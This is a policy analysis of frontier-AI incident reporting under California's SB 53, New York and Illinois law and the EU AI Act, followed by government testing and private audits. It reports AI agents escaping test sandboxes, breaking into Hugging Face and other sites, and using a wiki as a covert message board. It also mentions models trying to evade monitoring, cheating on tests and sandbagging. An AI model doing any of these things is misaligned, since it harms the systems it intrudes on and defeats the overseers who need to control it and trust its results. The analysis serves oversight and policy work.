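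Snow testified 16 days before the outside investigators published their report, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Cal OES needed details of the incident to judge whether OpenAI had to report it. If OpenAI had sent a report with only the minimum contents, Cal OES would have learned less from it than from what OpenAI had already published. The attorney general has since announced an investigation of the attack, which should produce much more information.

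### The near misses that the threshold leaves out

Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers, which staff restore within an hour. If no patient is hurt, the developer does not have to report the incident unless the deception clause applies. If the developer's loss of control over the agent causes even one injury, it must report the incident within 15 days. The agent has the same fault in both cases, and other developers could learn the same lesson from it.

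Stolen model weights are a worse case. A thief might not use them for years, and the theft isn't reportable under the first clause until it results in death or bodily injury. By then the thief could have made many copies. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if nobody has been hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures.

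They also point out that the government would learn little from a duty limited to mass harm, because it would hear about 50 deaths without a confidential portal. Wei and Heim list several other uses for incident information, including finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work, and estimating risks for insurance. Ideally there will be no such disasters, and even a few would provide very little data for any of these uses.

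Some near misses might appear in the internal-use summaries. For example, a large developer could mention that a model had tried to get around its monitoring, but SB 53 requires the developer to summarize its risk assessments, not to list such events.

The high threshold also means that Cal OES can't tell whether a developer that files no reports had no qualifying incidents or ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

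Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied to critics that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. The act requires an annual review of only three of its definitions, those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That review could change which companies have to report, but the legislature would have to decide on its own to reconsider what they report.

### Employees who can report what the company does not

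SB 53 also protects covered employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A frontier developer may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures or punish covered employees for making them.

An employee can therefore report some things that the company can lawfully withhold. Someone who believed that the hospital shutdown revealed a catastrophic danger could tell the attorney general, even though the company did not have to report the shutdown to Cal OES. The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief, but the danger does not need to have caused any deaths.

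An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps an employee who doesn't know the manager's private reasons. A court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

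Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation and tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director the employee has accused. This could have helped at Cruise, where the chief legal officer said he was unaware of a fact that dozens of employees had discussed.

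The whistleblower protection raises q, the chance of exposure. Suppose q is 10% without whistleblowers, and eight protected employees know about the incident. If each independently has a 3% chance of telling the attorney general, q rises to about 29%, enough to make reporting cheaper than silence in the earlier example. This assumes the attorney general acts on the tip and the company suffers the full cost of exposure. The cost may be much lower if the incident was below the threshold, because the company has not broken the reporting rule.

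It is also optimistic to assume that employees decide independently whether to speak up, since they hear the same reassurances from the same managers. If each of the 100 people at Cruise's crisis meeting had an independent 3% chance of speaking up, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them would, yet nobody corrected the account given to the regulators that day. Many at Cruise presumably thought the regulators had been told, and a legal protection doesn't help people who don't realize there is anything to report.

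The act defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem isn't covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of SB 53. That engineer has the weakest protection when the problem is dangerous but legal, as many near misses are.

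### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose current text is in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's is the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Four kinds, three of them requiring harm | Same definition | Same definition |
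| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief or a firm finding | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from records requests; officials may share incident reports | Exempt from records requests; officials may share incident reports and internal-use summaries | Exempt from records requests; the attorney general receives every incident report |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

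The New York date comes from a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois date from the governor's press release, as reported by MeriTalk SLG. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, many of the Illinois duties start in 2028. Under the statute, these include publishing a safety plan and hiring an outside auditor, but the incident-reporting section sets no later start date.

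The 72-hour deadline is stricter than its length suggests because it starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. In California, a developer could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. But a shorter deadline makes no difference if the event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, and a similar break-in at an American agency might not be reportable in any of the three states.

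New York shares information more freely within government. The state's new AI office can send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents wider access to incident reports as an improvement on California's law. Wider access may be an improvement, but it also gives a company worried about enforcement another reason to write less. None of the three laws includes a use limit.

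Illinois has whistleblower protections much like California's, while New York's act has no whistleblower section. The Illinois and New York laws both allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither lets private individuals sue over a breach of the act, though a victim can still sue over the harm.

All three states let developers follow an approved federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California wouldn't, so if Cal OES approved a federal rule, developers could comply with SB 53 without telling California anything.

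### Proposals to widen the duty

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends making near misses reportable and covering incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. This goes further than the proposals from Jeanmarie and the Frontier Model Forum, which would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. GovAI has the better case, because developers had spent that summer deciding for themselves which break-ins to mention.

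A duty to report near misses is hard to enforce because outsiders rarely see them. Three of GovAI's recommendations would help. Developers would have to preserve specified data, independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and an agent's actions would be easier to trace to whoever was responsible for it. If victims such as Hugging Face could identify an agent's developer themselves, staying silent would be much riskier for the developer.

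GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier paper from the think tank IAPS, proposed protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

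A state like California has difficulty finding an incentive valuable enough to offer companies. Relief from SB 53's own penalty would save a company at most $1 million per violation. Relief from other state enforcement would be worth more, but a state can't promise that the Federal Trade Commission or federal prosecutors won't act. Protection from private lawsuits might be worth the most, but it would leave victims to bear the cost. These problems are good reasons to run a trial before making any protections permanent. The state could check whether participating companies reported more near misses, and whether their reports included incidents that whistleblowers or outside researchers would otherwise have had to find.

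GovAI finally recommends requiring developers to plan repairs, checking that they carry them out, and sharing the lessons across the industry. SB 53 requires none of this after an incident, so a company may receive no follow-up after filing its short statement.

The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, focuses on making the existing law work. Its report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report presents this as a way to gather evidence for later policy without committing too early to rules that may not work. It covers practical choices such as which companies the law should apply to, how detailed safety plans should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It also concludes that California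 will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

California has so far been better at trusting developers than at verifying what they report. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand missing details. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers for this reason, and to be able to adjust the reporting rules as they learn which events matter. New York's AI office can make rules, but SB 53 lets Cal OES make rules only about which federal requirements to accept.

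The GovAI and Carnegie proposals are not entirely independent, since two of the Carnegie writers work at GovAI. Another has since joined Cal OES, and one has joined Anthropic.

### Would more reports mean more lawsuits and less useful information?

Companies can object that wider reporting duties would give plaintiffs' lawyers more material for lawsuits and send regulators too many trivial reports. An official who has to read many reports about harmless glitches may miss one about a stolen model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that badly designed reporting schemes can be "too broad to be actionable".

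The number of reports depends heavily on how "near miss" is defined. If five developers each filed 200 reports a year and an official spent three hours on each, the work would take 3,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs, which California can afford. But METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted as a near miss, a developer running millions of tests could produce more reports than any agency could read. A workable rule might require individual reports only when an agent reached a system it had no permission to enter or disabled its monitoring, and let companies report just the number of other cases.

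Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to keep the burden down. Developers could report most events periodically rather than one at a time, and in an emergency could send a brief notice first and details later. An agency could also stop asking about types of events it had come to understand well. These suggestions deal with most of the objection about volume.

The litigation objection is harder to answer. Arnold and Llerena propose clear confidentiality rules and letting companies anonymize and combine some reports. Anonymity would make it harder for plaintiffs to use a report, but also for officials to ask the company follow-up questions. One advantage of compulsory reporting is that filing a report no longer makes a company look unusually careless. Arnold and Llerena note that, at present, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

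But the reports could still be used as evidence. If California made near misses reportable and changed nothing else, companies would have to describe many more of their mistakes to a state whose attorney general could sue over them. They would probably comply by filing a lot of short and plain statements.

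## The European Union's reporting duty and the OpenAI investigation

A company that sends California a short and plain statement about an incident may get no follow-up questions. In the European Union, the office that receives incident reports can demand missing details and seek a large fine if the company doesn't provide them. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers the office questioned about break-ins by their own agents.

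### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires incident reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Wei and Heim, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions in July 2025 that made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI.

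Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), and where appropriate to national authorities.

An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

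- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is lower than California's, since one death is enough without any link to catastrophic risk, but it still excludes near misses.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so a code of practice published in July 2025 sets deadlines. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have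 both signed. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), they also promised to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable.

Under the code, a company can report what it knows in the first week and correct it later. This staged reporting addresses the excuse OpenAI gave in Australia, that it wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone.

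### Powers and fines

The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

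A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the company has to send, and the deadline. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if those fail.

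The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

A fine that large would change the result in the earlier example, where reporting costs a company 20 million and exposure costs it 100 million. If exposure also always led to a fine of 600 million, reporting would be cheaper than silence once the chance of exposure passed about 3%, instead of 20%. But the Commission may impose much less than the maximum, and it can't fine a company for not reporting something the law didn't require it to report.

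The AI Office also needs enough time to do its work. It employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* It waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export controls. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office needs more technical staff and stronger political backing.

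### Who can see a report

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the law to keep what they learn confidential, specifically including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must secure it properly. They must also delete it when they no longer need it, which reduces the amount of data a leak could expose.

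The confidentiality rules have several exceptions. Authorities can still exchange information with each other and issue public warnings, and they must hand over evidence when a member state's criminal law requires it. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them. EU trade secrets law also permits some disclosures, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

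Suppose a developer reports that its agent broke into a hospital in Germany. The AI Office could tell the German authorities, who might need the details to protect other hospitals. The developer's lawyers would therefore have to consider that German prosecutors might read anything it sends to the AI Office. Article 78 protects a company fairly well against publicity but gives it very little protection against a fine, because the AI Office is part of the institution that would impose one.

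The Commission makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. This protects a firm less than a use limit would. If OpenAI reports that its staff let a test continue after a security alert, it has not admitted to breaking the law, but the Commission knows about the alert and can ask why nobody stopped the test.

Lawsuits may be a smaller threat in Europe than in the United States, because the EU shelved a proposed law that would have made it easier to hold AI providers accountable for harm. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament complain that this left a gap, but it also makes reporting less legally risky for companies.

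### OpenAI's notice

OpenAI quickly told the Commission about its part in the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so the official presumably meant OpenAI's role in it. OpenAI published that role within about two days of discovering it, so if the official was right, the Commission heard even sooner, well within the code's five-day deadline.

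At that point the Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules, although it would be able to in less than two weeks. OpenAI was much quicker here than in Australia, which had no such duty, but the European law may not be the reason. OpenAI told Hugging Face about as quickly, though no reporting law required it to, and the attack was already in the news.

OpenAI's record of reporting less famous incidents is worse. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and independent security researchers made this public in September. The researchers believe the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, according to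 Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the German wiki that its agents used as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, was discussing the wiki on 7 September when he confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but he would not give its date. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have sent something about the wiki that Euractiv didn't count as a report.

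Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident was OpenAI's worst known incident. This is plausible, but OpenAI may not have known about some of the other incidents.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so Fischer and Presta think it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

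OpenAI's best argument against a duty to report may be that it never released the model chiefly responsible for the attack. The duty begins once a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, except testing in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which makes it awkward to apply to something that isn't yet a product.

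The Commission rejects this argument, but it has given different accounts of where the law starts to apply:

- It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.
- An unnamed official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* carries the statement.
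- Regnier said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market.

The second and third versions are close enough. The first is much broader, because it would cover a model that never leaves the building.

The escape-based reading makes practical sense because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not OpenAI planned to sell the model. But under this reading the duty depends on whether anything reached the European market, which the company learns only afterwards. Under the lifecycle reading, the company would have to manage the risk before the test began. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who think the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

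The Commission also has a simpler route, because a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the research model. If Sol was on the EU market by July, OpenAI had duties for it, however few agents used it. The Commission would still have to show that the incident was serious enough, and no court has ruled on any of these points.

### What the Commission did next

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned the safety and security of models, including outside testing and how companies monitor a model after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients.

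In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies facing questions. According to Punto Informatico, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, convened the EU's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, and the AI Office sent the requests on the panel's advice. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays the Euronews report.

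Virkkunen came closest to explaining what was missing when she met four journalists in Lisbon in November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had therefore asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said it asked on the previous Friday, 6 November, but Bloomberg's sources said October, so there may have been two rounds of questions.

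This complaint is as much about which incidents get reported as about the quality of any single report, because the AI Office would not have learned about RubyGems from even a perfect account of the Hugging Face attack.

Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had opened an investigation. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, telling Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission has so far found no breach and imposed no fine, and "investigation" is accurate only in the everyday sense that officials are asking questions.

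### Did reporting bring the questions on?

OpenAI reported an incident in July and was facing a formal probe by December. A lawyer at another developer could readily take that sequence as a reason to advise reporting less.

But the order of events is poor evidence that OpenAI's report provoked the Commission. The attack and OpenAI's role in it became public within days, so the Commission would have known about them anyway. If OpenAI had not reported the attack, officials would have had the same questions and would also have asked why there was no report. The questions Virkkunen described in Lisbon also came after outsiders had exposed RubyGems and the wiki. Those cases, which the Commission had to read about in the newspapers, probably did more to provoke it than the one OpenAI had reported promptly.

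However, some evidence suggests that openness may attract the Commission's attention. Virkkunen said that the Commission knew of incidents at other companies, but she named only OpenAI and Anthropic as receiving the new questions. Both had published accounts of their break-ins in July, while Google did not inform the public until September. The reason could also simply be that OpenAI had the most incidents and the most famous one.

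The questions would deter a company from reporting a future incident only if it believed that its notice, rather than the incident or the publicity, would prompt them. The company would also need a fair chance of keeping the incident quiet, and some confidence that silence was legal or at least that the Commission would struggle to prove it wasn't. By the time OpenAI contacted Brussels, none of these conditions held for the Hugging Face incident, except perhaps the last. All three could hold if the break-in were at a small European company that never noticed it.

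An example with invented figures shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a full report costs €2 million to prepare and has a 30% chance of starting an inquiry that costs the company €20 million. The expected cost of reporting is then €8 million. If the company stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being exposed and facing the same inquiry plus a €100 million fine for failing to report. The expected cost of silence is therefore €12 million, so the company reports.

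Now suppose the company's lawyers think the fine has only a one-in-four chance of being upheld in court, because the model was still in testing. The expected cost of not reporting drops to €4.5 million, and the company does not report. An inquiry is no more likely than before, but the duty is less clear, and the Commission has some control over that. Binding rules on which testing incidents must be reported would probably increase reporting more than a promise to ask fewer questions.

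If a report never led to an inquiry, reporting would cost the company only €2 million, and it would choose to report even though the fine for not reporting is uncertain. But it would have little reason to spend the full €2 million, because it could satisfy the duty on paper by sending three sentences for almost nothing, and the regulator wouldn't follow up. California's system works roughly this way. A regulator that can't follow up on notices that lack detail should expect to receive more of them, and it won't be able to tell which ones leave out something important.

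The AI Office needs to ask questions, but ideally it would follow up a full report with a short conversation and a thin one with a formal request. It took this approach to some extent with training data, where formal requests went only to companies that had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission has offered no comparably visible reward for reporting an incident well.

The Act could also have the Commission reduce fines for companies that report their own infringements. National authorities that fine companies over other AI systems must already consider whether the company reported its own infringement. The article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't include this factor, although it requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate and to take account of commitments under the code. The omission seems odd, because incidents at these companies are the hardest for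 outsiders to see. The Commission could partly fix this without a new law by announcing that it will treat a prompt and complete report as a reason to reduce a fine.

### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act does protect companies from fines in one setting, the regulatory sandbox. (This is unrelated to the software sandboxes the agents escaped from.) Under Article 57, a company and a national authority agree on a written plan to develop or test an AI system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The authority supervises the trial and advises the company on how to comply.

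If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act during the trial, but it remains liable for any damage to others. The authority can suspend the trial if the company can't adequately reduce a serious risk. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. The report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

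Sandboxes differ from incident reporting mainly in timing. A company in a sandbox gives the authority access before anything has gone wrong, when it has less to hide. If something later goes wrong, the authority already knows about the test, so the company gains much less by staying silent.

If OpenAI had run its hacking evaluation in a regulatory sandbox, the plan could have required it to cut the agents off from the internet and to stop the test after any sign of escape. Under such a plan, the security alert on 27 June would have obliged OpenAI to stop, and it would have lost its protection from fines by letting the test continue. Hugging Face could have claimed damages for the intrusion even if OpenAI had kept that protection. This arrangement is better for the public than forgiving fines after an incident, because the company has to accept the precautions first.

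A frontier developer probably couldn't use the arrangement today. National authorities run the sandboxes, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so a promise from a Spanish or Danish authority might not stop the Commission from fining OpenAI. A developer that runs thousands of internal tests also couldn't negotiate a plan for each one. It would have to agree on general terms for a whole class of tests, such as those that give an agent hacking tools.

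The Act as adopted in 2024 required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. It is unclear how many are running. Spain started early with a pilot that selected 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices. There is no public sign that a frontier developer has tested a model in any of the sandboxes. Small companies get priority access, which suggests that legislators had them in mind rather than frontier developers.

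## Model testing by government institutes and outside auditors

Frontier developers have been more willing to share their models with public bodies that cannot punish them. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept sharing models with national testers even though no rule required it.

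### Why developers let governments test their models

Neither institute can fine a developer or order it to change a model. Each gets access to models by agreement with the developer, which can negotiate the terms and refuse bad ones. This makes an institute close to an independent receiver, and a bad test result should harm a developer much less there than at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). However, most testing contracts are confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an institute may pass its results to an agency that can punish the developer.

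The developer also gets help from government experts with classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, whom a company could not easily hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and CAISI have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. AISI has more to offer, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. CAISI, the American institute, has far fewer people, and Sanger (2026) calls it a "bit player" in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*.

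Hersey's less flattering explanation is that developers hope voluntary testing will prevent strict rules. A company that already shows its models to government experts can argue that a law would add nothing. This gives the company a reason to allow only as much testing as it needs to make that argument, though it doesn't make the test results wrong.

### What the American terms allow

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

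The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions let testers see what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards, while testing only the safeguarded version mostly shows how well it refuses.

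The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second voluntary channel for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The developer of a qualifying model can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, to get the model early. The order rules out using this process as a basis for compulsory licensing.

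The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to the trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 May, government testers could start on 30 January, three months before the public release. A draft of the order allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

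The order requires government access to come with suitable protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, along with requirements on "use". Those requirements could limit how agencies use test results, but the order doesn't specify whether an agency could cite the results when enforcing another law.

The detailed framework might answer that question. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finished it on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the start date. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on them. The case for hiding the legal terms is much weaker, because companies need them to decide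 whether to be candid, and legislators need them to decide whether voluntary testing is enough.

### Late and incomplete access

Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April 2026, but the European Commission did not confirm an agreement on access until about 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). US export controls also held up the testing, and the Commission could not yet demand access.

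Even testers who get access to a model before release may have little time. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. The executive order has the same gap because it sets its timing by counting back from a planned release, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model in that attack.

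According to Hersey, civil society groups also worried in 2025 that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its testing commitments because of its new way of releasing models.

Outright refusals are harder to document, perhaps because a developer that never agrees to testing receives no specific requests that it could refuse. Brundage and colleagues wrote that Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic did, though xAI signed an agreement with CAISI a few months later. The researchers knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

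### What a tester can conclude

In the hypothetical hacking test from the discussion of trade secrets, the developer's model completed 31% of 200 tasks with ordinary instructions and 58% with a prompting method that staff had spent months developing.

An outside tester with black-box access, which means they can only ask the model questions and read its answers, might get it to score 35% on a test within three weeks. The tester can conclude that the model is at least that capable, but not that 35% is its limit. A better prompt might raise the score, or the model might be "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming.

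With access to internal records, the tester would find the 58% result in the developer's logs and could repeat the test to check it. Interviews and decision records would also show whether managers knew about the higher score when they approved the release. This access can expose sloppy testing and cherry-picked results, but not a test that the developer never ran or one that it ran and hid.

White-box access lets the tester examine the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes while answering. The tester can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses or holds back. If the retrained model completes 66% of the tasks, both earlier scores were too low. The model might still be capable of more, but the tester has much better reason to think 66% is close to its maximum.

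Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has, which is the least revealing kind. A few government institutes had seen internal documents or a model's step-by-step reasoning.

### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

Developers have good reason to resist giving testers deeper access, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Testers also need to keep their test questions secret.

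A simple solution is for the tester to work at the company's offices on a monitored company laptop. Companies negotiating a merger do something similar with "clean rooms", where a few people can study sensitive files without taking them away. A tester who has understood a training method could still describe it to someone else later.

A secure enclave can hide both secrets. It is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. A test could work as follows:

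1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may reveal at the end, such as one score for each type of task.
2. They load the program into the enclave. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of it, which both sides check against the version they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can unlock them.
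4. The program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. The developer never sees the questions, and the tester never sees the weights.
5. Only the agreed scores leave the enclave, which then erases everything else.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried secure enclaves with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The largest remaining risk is that the developer loads a safer model than the one it uses. The enclave can prove which weights it tested, but not that customers or the company's own staff are using the same ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and deployed models. That helps with a public product, but less with an internal model that the tester doesn't know exists. A flaw in the chip could also expose the weights. And because the test program is agreed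 in advance, testers can't follow a hunch as they could in the developer's office.

### Private audits

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work, with governments setting standards and supervising the auditors. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might audit them, so they could benefit from the proposal.

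The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the whole company as well as its products, because an auditor who checked only the public chatbot could correctly find it well protected and miss a riskier model that staff use internally with fewer restrictions.

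Four assurance levels would tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a finding | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; questions and answers, plus a few records about one system | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled prompting; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
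| 2 | Months; extensive records, staff interviews and partial technical access | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models, with continuous monitoring | The company made no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
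| 4 | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first level 1 audits.

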